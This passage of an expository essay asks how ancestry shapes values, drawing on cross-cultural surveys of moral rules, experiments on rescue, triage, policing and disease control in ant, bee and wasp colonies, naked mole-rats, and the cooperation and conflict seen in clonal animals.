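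We could not tell from ancestry alone whether a species had that drive. Even closely related monkeys can differ, as rhesus macaques have strict hierarchies and Tonkean macaques have much looser ones. Birds also form hierarchies, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from research on hens. We could better predict whether another species would value equality by knowing whether its ancestors gained by outranking one another than by knowing whether they were mammals.

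### Moral rules in 60 and 256 societies

Rank has also given humans values that conflict with equality, such as obedience to elders and chiefs. Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies from six world regions to find out which values are widespread. They started from a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

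The team collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources published over about 300 years. Two team members read them all and marked whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled their disagreements by discussion. This produced 962 moral judgements, and in 961 people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs reported that people in Chuuk approved of respecting property.

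The near-unanimity is less surprising given the coding rules. The mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and English words like "loyalty" already imply approval. Still, the readers looked for societies that condemned any of the seven behaviours and found none.

They found approval of respecting property in 90 percent of the societies, helping kin in 78 percent, helping the group in 73 percent and returning favours in 72 percent. Respect for superiors appeared in 58 percent, bravery in 53 percent and fair division in only 15 percent. A value's absence may only mean that no ethnographer wrote about it, since better-documented societies tended to show more of the seven. The figure for fairness is especially unreliable. Many peoples praised sharing, but the study counted only cases in which dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The third reader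 had included ordinary sharing, and the readers' initial agreement on this category was poor.

The survey is evidence against treating equality as the human norm and deference as a corruption of it, though it does not show that deference is four times as common as fairness. Boehm's foragers and the societies that honour chiefs have the same ancestry but have dealt with rank in opposite ways.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to look for words associated with each of the seven values. They checked this method against the earlier hand-coding and found that it worked. They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor variations by region and by how people got their food. This study adds many societies, but it is not fully independent of the first, because the two share an author,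 the seven categories and the same kind of ethnographic archive.

Categories chosen in advance can miss values that do not fit them. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether such schemes capture the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment. The 60-society survey did not test rules about chastity, purity or what gods and ancestors expect, although such rules appeared in its sources. It also could not measure which values people put first. It reports only an impression that family outranked the group in some societies and the reverse in others, and that a duty of revenge sometimes gave way to keeping the peace. Human societies may therefore approve of many of the same things but rank them differently.

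### Universal among humans

All 256 societies belong to one species, which limits what they can show about the influence of ancestry. Fish swim without horizontal tails, but someone who had seen only whales might think that swimming required one, because every whale has one. We have no second species with moral rules for comparison, so a value found in every human society could be a requirement of social life or a peculiarity of apes.

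Curry and colleagues derive their seven values from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, which is not specific to primates. This gives a reason to expect some of those values in other intelligent species. Any two animals that can help or cheat each other face a problem that returning favours would solve. Many animals defer to whoever already holds a territory, so respect for possession does not require a human brain or mammalian ancestry.

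But a species may not face every problem on the list. According to Cosmides and colleagues, friends must return favours to stay friends, while close relatives can keep receiving help without repaying it. A colony of clones might therefore have little need for reciprocity except with outsiders. Bravery and deference settle contests between rivals, so they matter less where rivals are few. Cooperation may also exist without morality. Bloom points out that rats and dogs cooperate but presumably have no notion of right or duty.

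Whether a species could lack some human values and keep the rest depends on how the mind produces values. Cosmides and colleagues argue that humans have separate evolved systems for dealing with mates, kin, friends and rivals, each of which produces its own intuitions about how people should behave. If so, a species that never had mates might have a morality much like ours with the sexual part missing. Other researchers think humans inherit a general ability to learn norms and get the norms themselves from their culture. In that case, the effects of removing sex or rank from a species' history would be harder to predict.

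The table rates the evidence for where each value came from, which is often weaker than the evidence that the value is common.

| Human value | Proposed source | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devotion to one's own children | Parenting | Strong for the motive, weaker for the sense of duty |
| Compassion for the helpless | Parenting | Moderate; rodent experiments support it, but milk-feeding alone does not produce comforting between adults |
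| Romantic love | Sex, perhaps building on parenting | Weak; it is widespread, but its origin is uncertain |
| Sexual fidelity | Sex | Moderate; jealousy is more severe where fathers invest more |
| Sexual modesty | Sex | Weak; often called universal, with little systematic data |
| Conspicuous generosity and art | Sex | Weak; people like kind partners for other reasons too |
| Respect for superiors | Rank | Moderate; other apes show deference, and many societies praise it |
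| Equal standing | Rank, as a reaction against dominance | Moderate; foragers restrain bullies, but their way of life also favours equality |
| Fair shares | Cooperation in general | Moderate in theory; the surveys measured it poorly |
| Returning favours | Cooperation in general | Moderate; the theory is general, but close kin need it less |
| Respect for property | Cooperation in general | Moderate; very widespread in humans, with parallels in many animals |

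## How insect colonies and mole-rats treat their members

Biologists can record which members of an insect colony the others feed, rescue, evict or kill, although hive insects have no moral rules to survey. These records show that workers are not always treated as expendable, nor are they always selfless. Some colonies nurse their injured, and some workers lay their own eggs whenever the others fail to stop them.

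### Drones, rival queens and old workers

Darwin's bees thought it a duty to kill their brothers, and real workers do turn on the drones at the end of summer. Drones gather no food and contribute only by mating with queens. When the mating season ends, workers stop feeding them and drag them out of the hive, where they starve or die of cold. This hostility depends on the colony's circumstances, and a colony that has lost its queen usually keeps its drones for longer. If it fails to raise a new queen, it will soon have no more workers, and its sons will be its last chance to leave descendants.

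Queens kill one another too. A honeybee colony that is replacing its queen rears several at once, and the first to emerge usually stings her rivals in their cells or fights them once they emerge. Workers sometimes guard the unopened cells against her when the colony is about to send out another swarm, which will need its own queen.

Older workers face most of the danger. A honeybee spends her first weeks cleaning cells and feeding larvae, and only later starts foraging, the job most likely to kill her. If she foraged first, she would often die before she had fed any larvae. When she starts foraging seems to depend on how long she has left to live, which usually shrinks with age. Woyciechowski and Moroń reported in 2009 that honeybees began foraging earlier if the researchers had shortened their life expectancy.

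Some workers die defending the colony in ways that queens do not. A honeybee worker dies after stinging a mammal because her barbed sting stays in its skin, while a queen has a smoother sting that she can use repeatedly. *Queens stay, workers leave* describes ants and termites that burst and cover attackers in sticky fluid, which nobody has seen a queen do. It also reports that individuals likely to take over breeding avoid risky jobs such as defence. In the termite *Neocapritermes taracua*, old workers carry more of the blue crystals that make their bursting toxic, and they burst more readily than young ones. Self-sacrifice in the biological sense does occur, but mostly among animals with little prospect of breeding and few working days left.

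### Killing infected pupae

The garden ant *Lasius neglectus* nurses its young but kills some that become infected. In *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018) put spores of a deadly fungus on pupae, the immobile stage between larva and adult, and left them with workers. The workers first groomed the pupae, which removes spores. Between two and ten days after exposure, they tore open some of the cocoons, bit holes in the pupae and sprayed them with poison, mostly formic acid. Most of these pupae were still alive when the workers opened their cocoons, and the fungus inside them was not yet contagious.

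To test how well the workers chose, the researchers removed some pupae and incubated them. The fungus grew and produced spores in 85 percent of the pupae the workers had unpacked, but in only 25 percent of those they had left alone. Perhaps one unpacked pupa in seven would have been harmless to the colony. The workers recognised infected pupae by smell. When the researchers washed off the pupae's waxy coating, workers unpacked 72 percent fewer.

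The killing protected the rest of the colony. In groups with eight workers per pupa, the workers reduced the number of pupae that became infectious by 95 percent when given five days. In another experiment, 42 percent of the ants that shared a nest with a spore-covered corpse died of the fungus, while none caught it from a corpse that workers had already treated.

Infected ant pupae may bring about their own deaths. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies*, kept infected and healthy pupae either alone or with two workers. They had fed the workers sugar containing a heavier form of carbon to distinguish the pupae's own wax from wax the workers had rubbed onto them. In 323 worker pupae, two compounds in the wax became more abundant only when a pupa was both infected and with workers. Infection made the pupae's immune genes more active whether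 or not workers were present, so the change in smell was not simply a side effect of fighting the disease.

Dawson and colleagues then coated healthy pupae with an extract from the signalling ones. Workers unpacked more of these pupae than of those coated with a control extract, although the difference for worker pupae only just reached statistical significance.

The 103 queen pupae gave no such signal, even though they had received about ten times as many spores. They apparently had less need to signal because they were recovering, and were not hiding an illness that would have condemned a worker. Their infection peaked and then fell almost threefold, while in worker pupae it kept growing. Immune genes were also more active in healthy queen pupae than in healthy worker pupae. Dawson and colleagues expect that a queen pupa would signal too if the infection overwhelmed her, but they have not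 tested this.

Dawson and colleagues argue that the signal could evolve because workers are close relatives, so a dying pupa's genes survive in the relatives she protects. But this explanation may not fit the ants they studied, which came from populations where many queens share a network of nests and a pupa's neighbours may be only distant kin. The signal may have evolved in ancestors that lived in separate families. Pull and colleagues have seen *Lasius niger*, a related ant that does not form such networks, kill infected pupae too, though this does not show that its pupae send the signal.

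Wilson's termite speaker praised the joy of giving up one's body when sick. An infected pupa that gives off a smell does something similar, but shows no sign of joy or consent. Dawson and colleagues compare it to an infected cell, which isn't thought to consent when it attracts the immune cells that will destroy it.

### Carrying the injured home

Matabele ants (*Megaponera analis*) live in sub-Saharan Africa and eat only termites. Several hundred at a time march to a termite feeding site, fight the soldiers there and march back together. Termite soldiers bite off the ants' legs or clamp onto them and do not let go. *Saving the injured* (Frank, Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) reports that nestmates carried home 154 ants over 53 observed raids.

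To measure the benefit of being carried, the researchers made 60 of these injured ants walk back alone. Nineteen died, most of them killed by spiders, compared with two of 20 healthy ants. Ants that nestmates carried were almost never in danger on the way, and 38 of 40 marked ants joined later raids, some within an hour. Ants that had lost two legs could run about as fast as healthy ones a day later.

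Rescue benefits these colonies because they cannot easily replace their workers. Nestmates carry home nine to 15 injured ants a day, while the colony raises only about 13 new ones. If roughly a third of the injured would otherwise die on the way, rescue saves three to five ants a day. Frank and colleagues estimated with a mathematical model that rescue allows a colony to be 28.7 percent larger. In the model, the benefit is greatest when injuries are common and rarely fatal and rescued ants survive for a long time afterward. The honeybee queen in Khoury's model lays 2,000 eggs a day, or 13 in under ten minutes, so her colony would gain far less by fetching injured foragers.

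Ants with fatal injuries, such as a missing abdomen, stayed behind at the hunting ground. A follow-up, *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair, 2018), compared ants missing two legs with ants missing five. The table combines its results with those of the earlier experiments.

| Ant placed in the path of a raiding column | What the other ants did |
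|---|---|
| Missing two legs, column going home | Carried home 9 of 20 |
| Missing five legs, column going home | Carried home 1 of 20 |
| Missing two legs, column going out | Ignored it |
| Missing two legs, from another colony | Attacked it and removed it from the column |
| Healthy, coated with the contents of a gland in the jaw | Carried it home |

The gland releases two sulphur compounds that work as a call for help. A lightly injured ant also folds up like a pupa when a nestmate touches her, which makes her easy to carry. Ants missing five legs flailed and spun instead. Nestmates investigated them for longer than they did lightly injured ants, but mostly failed to pick them up. When the researchers applied the two compounds to these ants, nestmates tried harder and carried more of them home.

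The result resembles triage, but no ant has to judge who is worth saving. The worst injured go untreated because they don't call properly or hold still. Intelligent descendants of such ants might inherit an urge to help anyone who called and cooperated, and no inclination to weigh the caller's usefulness. On reflection, they might then be troubled that those who could not call went without help.

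The injured ants also behaved differently depending on whether other ants were near. Ants missing two legs moved slowly and kept falling over when next to the column, but walked much faster when alone on the trail. In one filmed case, an ant that had barely moved while the column passed set off after it as soon as the last ants had gone by. A human who did this would seem to be exaggerating, but moving slowly near possible rescuers and quickly where there might be spiders would be useful to an ant even if she had no idea of deceiving anyone.

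### Treating wounds

An injured ant that gets home can still die if its wound becomes infected. Nestmates hold the stump of the leg in their jaws and lick the wound for up to four minutes at a time. In the follow-up study, 80 percent of injured ants kept alone on soil died within a day, compared with 10 percent of those that nestmates had treated.

Frank, Kesner and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society*, looked for the reason. They cut a hind leg off each ant and infected the wound with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Within 36 hours, 93 percent of the ants kept alone died, but only 8 percent of those returned to their nest did. Nestmates sometimes treated wounds with an antimicrobial secretion from the metapleural gland, on the thorax. They used it more on infected wounds than on clean ones, especially ten to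 12 hours after the injury, when untreated ants begin to die. The researchers then plugged this gland in every ant of some small colonies. All 12 infected ants in those colonies died, compared with four of the 12 whose nestmates could use the gland. Clean wounds healed equally well in both groups, so the plugging itself had probably not harmed the ants.

Florida carpenter ants have lost this gland and amputate instead. A nestmate licks the wound, moves up to the base of the leg and bites until the leg comes off. *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (Frank, Buffat and colleagues, 2024) reports that nestmates amputated the leg of 21 of 24 ants with an infected wound on the femur, the upper part of the leg. All 21 survived, and the other three died. Nestmates did not amputate for any of 24 infected wounds on the tibia, further down the leg, but licked these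 wounds for longer than those on the femur.

The difference makes medical sense. When the researchers amputated legs themselves an hour after infection, it saved ants with femur wounds but not those with tibia wounds. Bacteria seem to spread faster from the tibia, because a cut there spares the femur muscles that keep the ant's blood moving. The ants take at least 40 minutes to remove a leg, which is too slow for a tibia wound. Frank and colleagues conclude that the ants can tell where a wound is and adapt their treatment. The ants need not know why the treatment works, since selection would favour colonies whose workers happened to amputate for the right wounds.

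Florida carpenter ants amputated legs with clean femur wounds about as often as legs with infected ones, so they weren't responding to infection. Another carpenter ant, *Camponotus maculatus*, also removes injured legs whether or not they are infected, according to the University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025). In that species, amputation more than doubled the survival rate of injured workers.

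### Ants in traps

Ants of several other species try to free nestmates from antlions, insect larvae that wait for prey at the bottom of sandy pits. Rescuers dig, pull at the victim's legs or attack the antlion's jaws, and may become prey themselves. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* reports 25 ant species known to rescue nestmates, out of many thousands, although biologists have looked for the behaviour in only a few.

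Miler (2016), in *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, tested whether an ant's remaining lifespan affects how readily other ants try to rescue her. He shortened some ants' lives by exposing them to carbon dioxide for an hour and a half, and the next day dropped either a treated or an untreated ant into an antlion's pit. Another ant tried to help in 34 of 90 trials with short-lived victims and in 50 of 90 trials with untreated ones. Rescuers also started later, gave up sooner and attacked the antlion less often when the victim was short-lived.

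Miler suggests that dying ants may hold back their calls for help, which would spare the colony a risky rescue that gains it little. But he recorded the rescuers' behaviour, not the calls, and the gas may simply have left the victims too weak to call. He also mentions a result that fits poorly with his suggestion. In another ant, *Cataglyphis cursor*, nurses received less help than foragers, although nurses usually have longer to live. Foragers may be better at calling because they are the ones who meet antlions.

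### Eating eggs and killing surplus queens

Honeybee workers care for their nestmates but remove eggs that other workers lay. Ratnieks and Visscher reported this behavior in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), and theory predicts it for colonies whose queen has mated with many males. In experiments on policing, researchers moved eggs into test cells with forceps and counted the survivors. Workers killed about 98 percent of the worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's, a loss that would make policing very wasteful.

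Much of that waste came from the method. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* tracked queen-laid eggs that had not been moved. Over two days, workers wrongly removed 9.6 percent of those in drone cells and 4.1 percent of those in worker cells. The queen replaced most of them within three days, leaving a loss of between one and two eggs in every hundred. Policing also occurs outside honeybees. *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris* (Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks, 2005) reports direct observations of policing by both workers and the queen.

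Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared 10 species of eusocial wasps and the honeybee and found that workers lay less where policing is stricter, as expected if policing discourages laying. In honeybee colonies with a queen, at most about one worker in 1,000 has active ovaries, compared with about one in 100 in the common wasp. Wenseleers and Ratnieks conclude that enforcement, more than kinship, keeps modern workers from breeding.

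A comparison of so few species cannot rule out other causes, since the species also differ in colony size and way of life. Further evidence comes from honeybee colonies that lose their queen and fail to replace her, where policing breaks down and many workers start to lay eggs. But the queen's scent suppresses workers' ovaries, so the loss of that scent could also explain the laying.

"Enforced" describes how selection worked over many generations. A worker whose ovaries never develop may have nothing to fear and no wish to lay eggs. Intelligent descendants of her species might regard childlessness as natural, even though their ancestors' colonies had made breeding futile. Descendants of wasps whose workers still lay eggs and lose them might see childlessness as an injustice.

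Some bees also conflict over who becomes a queen. Honeybee workers control this by feeding only a few larvae the diet that produces queens. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens and workers grow up in identical sealed cells on similar food, so a larva's caste depends more on her own development. In some species as many as a fifth of the females become queens, far more than the colony can use, and workers kill most of them soon after they emerge. Wilson's termites believed in the sanctity of caste, but in *Melipona* colonies a female's interest in which caste she joins can conflict with the interests of the workers.

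### Naked mole-rats

Naked mole-rats also live in colonies with one breeding queen, so they can help show which of these habits come from hive life and which come from being an insect.

The mole-rat queen keeps her position at least partly by force. She patrols the tunnels and shoves other colony members. In 1992, Hudson Reeve reported that queens shoved larger and less closely related workers most, and that workers did less when he removed the queen. He proposed that shoving keeps lazy workers busy, but Jacobs and Jarvis found no support for this idea in 1996. Her aggression may have more to do with breeding, since females who live apart from her can become fertile within weeks. When she dies, several females may fight for her place, sometimes to the death.

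Mole-rats also distinguish sharply between members and outsiders. They often attack strangers, whom they recognise partly by smell. Alison Barker and colleagues showed in 2021 that each colony also has its own dialect. They recorded 36,190 soft greeting chirps from 166 animals in seven colonies and trained a computer program to identify the animal and its colony from a chirp. Mole-rats responded more to recordings in their own colony's dialect. Three pups raised in foreign colonies learned the dialect of their adoptive colony. In a colony that lost its queen, the dialect became less uniform until a new queen took over.

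Adoption shows that membership depends on upbringing as well as kinship. The same is true of ants, which learn the smell of the nest they grow up in. Slave-making ants exploit this by stealing pupae, which later work for them. If an intelligent species' loyalty grew from such habits, it might extend to any child raised in the colony but to no adult from outside.

Nearly all members of a mole-rat colony help look after the queen's pups, although only she nurses them. Watarai and colleagues reported in 2018 that non-breeding females became more responsive to pups' calls after eating the droppings of a pregnant queen, which contain the hormone oestradiol. Hormones prompt parental care in other mammals too, so a hormonal cause does not make the helpers' response less genuine than a mother's.

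Hostility to outsiders and an enforced monopoly on breeding therefore do not require insect ancestry. They may not require eusocial life either, because chimpanzees attack neighbouring groups, and dominant female meerkats drive out rivals and kill their pups. Mole-rats have no known suicidal defence like the barbed sting or the bursting termite, and most workers could still breed if they had the chance. Such defences may depend on workers permanently giving up reproduction. One unusual rodent is a small sample, though, and it cannot show what a mammal with truly sterile workers would be like.

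### Care, usefulness and feeling

Insects spend time and take risks to keep injured or sick individuals alive, but mostly those that can still contribute to the colony. Matabele ants carry home injured nestmates that will fight again. Garden ants groom an infected pupa if they can still save it, and otherwise kill it.

"Value to the colony" can explain opposite results, however. In *Cataglyphis cursor*, foragers received more help than nurses, which their greater exposure to antlions explains, but if nurses had received more, their longer lives would have explained that too. The idea is more convincing where researchers can measure harms and benefits separately, as they did with the walk home and the two kinds of leg wound.

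None of these experiments tested whether ants would care for a nestmate who could never be useful again. People often care for relatives with severe dementia, which is some of the best evidence that people value individuals for their own sake. The closest case in ants is that of workers missing five legs, but these ants did not call for help or hold still, which may be why their nestmates left them.

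Frank concluded in TheScienceBreaker that rescue can evolve through mechanisms unrelated to empathy. The experiments support this, since a smell was enough to make ants carry home healthy nestmates and even frozen corpses. But a simple trigger does not rule out feeling, since a recording of a crying baby can bring a worried parent to an empty cot.

Whether an injured insect suffers is a separate question from whether her rescuer is distressed by the injury. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found in 2022 that bumblebees avoided uncomfortably hot feeders when cooler ones were equally sweet, but used the hot ones more when those were sweeter. The bees were therefore weighing heat against reward, not just recoiling by reflex. This would be expected if they felt pain, but it does not prove that they do. There is less evidence that rescuers are distressed. The stress hormones of Burkett's voles rose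 with those of a distressed companion, but the ant experiments recorded only what rescuers did, not how a nestmate's injury affected them.

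## What clonal animals show about identity and cooperation

By Hamilton's rule, selection favours any sacrifice that helps a clone-mate more than it harms the animal making it. Worker bees are not clones, so clonal animals are a better test of how much cooperation shared genes can produce on their own.

Shared genes are not enough to make helpers common among clonal animals. Johnson, Whitfield and colleagues (2002), in *Clonal mixing in the soldier-producing aphid Pemphigus spyrothecae*, point out that only a few groups have helper castes. Nearly all aphids clone themselves for part of the year, yet *Patrolling and Cleaning* counts only about 80 social species among more than 5,100. Even among clones, a sacrifice has to bring some benefit. All soldier-producing aphids spend part of their life cycle in galls, hollow growths they cause on plants. A gall provides food and shelter for months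 and has at most a small opening to defend. Social life has evolved at least 17 times in aphids, according to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, compared with once in ants and fewer than 11 times in wasps and bees.

### Soldiers in galls and snails

The aphid *Pemphigus spyrothecae* lives in galls on poplar trees. A single female founds each colony, and all her descendants in the gall are clones. Between a quarter and a half of them are soldiers, which attack predators and push waste out of the gall. Soldiers are not sterile, but they stay in the first stage of growth about three times as long as other young aphids, and most of them probably die without breeding. *Specialised placement of morphs within the gall of the social aphid* (Pike, 2007) found that soldiers gathered near the opening, while mature breeders and winged adults tended to stay at the far end. In another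 species, young aphids repair a damaged gall by releasing body fluid and kneading it into a plaster. Those that survive the repair will probably die from loss of fluid, according to Discover's *Aphid Suicide Squads Save Colonies With Body Ooze*.

In 2011 Ryan Hechinger and colleagues reported a soldier caste in trematodes, parasitic flatworms that multiply asexually inside snails. UC San Diego's *Human-Infecting Parasite Produces Sterile Soldiers Like Ants and Termites* describes a more extreme case, *Haplorchis pumilio*, whose soldiers have no reproductive organs, although even unborn breeders have them. A soldier is less than half a millimetre long, but its mouth is five times larger than a breeder's, and it kills rival parasites by sucking out their insides. Hechinger and Dan Metz calculated that this species caused about 94 percent of the deaths in conflicts among the invasive trematodes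 that infect the same snail in Southern California.

Not all trematodes have soldiers either. In *Social Organization in Parasitic Flatworms*, Garcia-Vedrenne, Quintana and colleagues (2016) found permanent soldiers in four more species but none in a fifth. Clonal reproduction therefore makes extreme self-sacrifice possible in very different animals, but does not guarantee it.

### Wasps that kill their brothers

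The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs inside moth eggs. As the caterpillar grows, a single wasp egg divides into 1,000 to 2,000 genetically identical embryos. Most become larvae that eat the caterpillar and develop into adults. Others, nearly all of them female, become soldiers that fight competitors and die without breeding. A mother often lays one female and one male egg in the same host, so a clone of sisters has to share its food with a clone of brothers.

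In an experiment published in 2004, researchers injected dyed embryos into caterpillars that already contained a female clone, then looked for dye in the soldiers' guts. The attack rate was 18 percent against full sisters from another egg, 52 percent against brothers and about 76 percent against unrelated wasps. Starving the caterpillars made food much scarcer for the wasps but hardly changed these rates. The soldiers seemed to respond to kinship rather than the amount of competition.

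A later experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014), found the reverse. The researchers put single soldiers in dishes with embryos of the opposite sex and watched each for an hour. Soldiers of both sexes were more likely to bite more closely related embryos. The researchers had to use soldiers that develop late and mainly fight other species, and these soldiers may be worse at distinguishing kin. The result casts doubt on the idea that soldiers adjust their aggression to the exact degree of kinship. It doesn't show that they attack their own clone, because the embryos were all of the opposite sex and so could not be the soldiers' clones.

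Female soldier wasp larvae kill most of their brothers, and this may benefit even the brothers' genes. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male* (Otsuki, Uka and colleagues, 2019) reports that in broods reared over five years, only about 40 to 120 of every 2,000 emerging wasps were male. Females usually mate on the dead caterpillar as soon as they emerge, so a few males can fertilise them all. Each male that dies leaves food for another female, who can mate with his surviving, genetically identical brothers. A brood of 2,000 needs only 96 males if each can mate with 20 females, or 40 if each can mate with 50.

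This calculation ignores matings away from the caterpillar, which Otsuki and colleagues consider too rare to matter. Earlier researchers thought such matings gave brothers and sisters a real conflict of interest. Male larvae also often hide from the soldiers by staying in the caterpillar's fat. Otsuki and colleagues suggest that they hide because some males must survive, but males would also be expected to hide if being killed were bad for them. Even if Otsuki and colleagues are right, hiding tends to keep a larva alive when its death would help its clone. Intelligent descendants of such larvae might fear death as much as humans do.

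### Intruders and border fights

An aphid that enters another clone's gall can eat the food its residents defend without helping to defend it. Johnson and colleagues describe a 2001 study in which Patrick Abbot and colleagues examined seven galls of *Pemphigus obesinymphae*. An average of 41 percent of the aphids were unrelated to the gall's founder. These intruders contributed less to defence than the residents did and grew up faster, which would let them breed sooner.

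Intruders are less common in *Pemphigus spyrothecae*. Johnson and colleagues used genetic markers to show that intruders made up 10.4 percent of the aphids sampled from 13 galls, ranging from 0 to 59 percent in individual galls. All the wingless aphids they trapped moving between galls were soldiers. Some intruders had evidently bred in their new galls, so a soldier that would probably have died without offspring in her home gall can reproduce in another.

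Many aphids show little sign of recognising their clone-mates. On bamboo leaves in Taiwan, the aphid *Astegopteryx bambusae* butts other aphids to take over their feeding sites. Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, genotyped 75 pairs of duellists and found that 42 of the pairs were clone-mates. Relatedness had no detectable effect on which aphids fought, how long they fought or which one won. In duels between aphids of different ages, the older one won 83 percent of the time.

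These duels may not contradict the prediction that clones shouldn't compete. A duel lasts about three minutes and causes no visible injury, and a good feeding site is worth more to an older aphid that will soon give birth. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that duels let the more valuable aphid feed, with little loss to either. If so, members of a clonal species could often push and shove each other without any underlying conflict of interest. Aphid species may differ, since *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* reports that pea aphids do respond to whether their neighbours are clone-mates.

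Sea anemones distinguish more clearly between their own clone and others. Those that reproduce asexually generally do not attack members of their own clone. *Anthopleura elegantissima* forms large clones on seaside boulders, with a bare strip where two clones meet. When anemones from different clones touch, they hit each other with special tentacles that leave patches of stinging cells. Small, well-armed anemones do much of the fighting, while larger ones further back are more likely to breed. UC Davis's *Anemone Armies Battle to a Standoff* describes warriors reaching over from several rows behind the front.

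Anemones show that an animal can be peaceful towards its clone and hostile to everyone else without feeling loyalty or hatred, since they have no brain. But if a species with this history became intelligent, it might well find it natural to divide the world into its own clone and strangers. Humans also favour their own groups, but they have many degrees of kinship and friendship in between.

### Policing among near-identical ants

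The clonal raider ant has no queens. All its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into more workers, and the average relatedness within a colony is 0.99. Even so, workers sometimes drag a nestmate out of the nest, hold her down by her legs and bite and sting her for hours or days, often until she dies. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013) investigated why in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*.

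These colonies alternate between two phases. For about 18 days the workers stay in the nest and lay eggs. Once the eggs hatch, the workers stop laying for about 16 days and raid other ants' nests to feed the larvae. When Teseo and colleagues removed the larvae, the workers' ovaries became active again, so the larvae had been suppressing them. *Offspring chemical control of adult reproductive transitions in a social insect* has since identified an airborne chemical, produced only by larvae, that stops adults from laying.

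Nestmates attack the few ants that keep their ovaries active when larvae are present. Of 201 victims, 92.5 percent belonged to a highly fertile type that makes up about 5 percent of a normal colony. About 85 percent of the attacks happened during the raiding phase, when no ant should be laying eggs. If these ants went unchecked, the colony would lose its cycle and have to feed young of all ages at once.

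Teseo and colleagues tested whether the victims belonged to a separate, selfish lineage. In eight colonies, victims and attackers were identical at every genetic marker examined, and in two others the small differences did not match who attacked whom. The researchers estimate that colonies attack between 0.09 and 0.9 percent of their members, which is too many for new mutations to explain. They think the victims' genes are probably just switched on and off differently. The attackers may recognise victims by smell, since victims had a distinctive mix of waxes on their bodies.

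*Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* had already reported policing in another clonal species, but later work showed that this species' colonies often contain more than one clone, so the raider ants are a cleaner case. Teseo and colleagues acknowledge that policing could have begun in a sexual ancestor as a response to genetic conflict. It now seems to persist because it keeps the colony running efficiently.

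Shared genes therefore do not remove the need for enforcement. In Hamilton's terms, a raider ant that lays at the wrong time is more like a worker who misses a signal than a cheat, because she has the same interests as the ants that attack her. A reflective species with this history might not distinguish between criminals and people who are ill, as humans do, and it might punish harmless mistakes harshly. Unlike the ants, it could also learn to correct such mistakes without killing anyone.

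### Cells and cancer

The human body is a clone too, because its trillions of cells descend from one fertilised egg. Nearly all of them will leave no descendants once the body dies. Many die earlier for the body's benefit. Skin cells, for example, die to form a protective layer, and cells infected by a virus often destroy themselves.

Cancer begins when some cells stop cooperating, usually because of mutations. Suppose a mutation makes a liver cell divide without limit. The cell still shares almost all its genes with its neighbours, but they lack the new variant, so under Hamilton's rule they count as unrelated. Selection within the body favours the mutant cells because they multiply faster, even though they may eventually kill the body and themselves with it.

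The immune system destroys some cancer cells, and Teseo and colleagues compare this to the way raider ants kill nestmates that ignore the larvae. Bodies are also protected because each new one starts from a single cell. Most cancers die with the body in which they arose, and the cells of the next body are again almost identical. An aphid colony founded by one female is protected in the same way, but a clone that spreads by splitting into large groups may carry its mutant members along.

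Some selfish lineages have escaped in this way. Tasmanian devils pass a cancer to one another by biting, and it has outlived the animal in which it arose by decades. Teseo and colleagues compare such cancers to a line of Cape honeybee workers that clone themselves and live as parasites in the colonies of another honeybee subspecies. Conflict can even arise without mutation. Dagg notes in *Genetic conflict within aphid clones* that a female aphid has two X chromosomes but passes only one to each son, so a single clone can produce two genetically different kinds of brothers.

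### What a clonal mind might lack

Romantic love, jealousy and concern about paternity would have no obvious function in a species that never had sex. But most of the animals described here do have sex at some point. Aphids usually have a sexual generation once a year, adult trematodes mate inside their final host, and anemones release eggs and sperm. Their intelligent descendants might treat courtship as a rare event that concerns the whole clone, or as something only one generation in ten does.

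Clonal minds might also distinguish less between duties to different relatives. A human's relatedness is 1/2 to a child, 1/4 to a niece and 1/8 to a first cousin, and people usually feel that they owe more to a child than to a cousin. In a pure clone, relatedness is 1 to all three and roughly 0 to members of other clones, so a mother would have no genetic reason to prefer her own daughter to her sister's. She might still prefer a daughter she had raised, without thinking that kinship justified the preference. Prairie voles, for example, comfort unrelated cagemates but not strangers.

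Fear of death would probably still be useful to a clonal species, even if copies of the individual survived, because most deaths bring the clone no gain. When a ladybird eats a feeding aphid, for example, the clone has one fewer aphid and nothing in return. But the fear would probably give way easily when others were in danger. It might also vary with role, as it would if *Pemphigus* soldiers and breeders had feelings that matched their positions in the gall.

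An intelligent clonal species might think of its lineage as the thing that lives and dies, much as some people think of a family or nation. It might or might not also care about each member. Its treatment of outsiders is easier to guess, since the wasps, flatworms and anemones all attack competitors from outside the clone. But those animals compete for a caterpillar, a snail or a patch of rock, which they can't easily share. Intelligent clones that could trade might have more reason to get along.

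### Copies without shared memories

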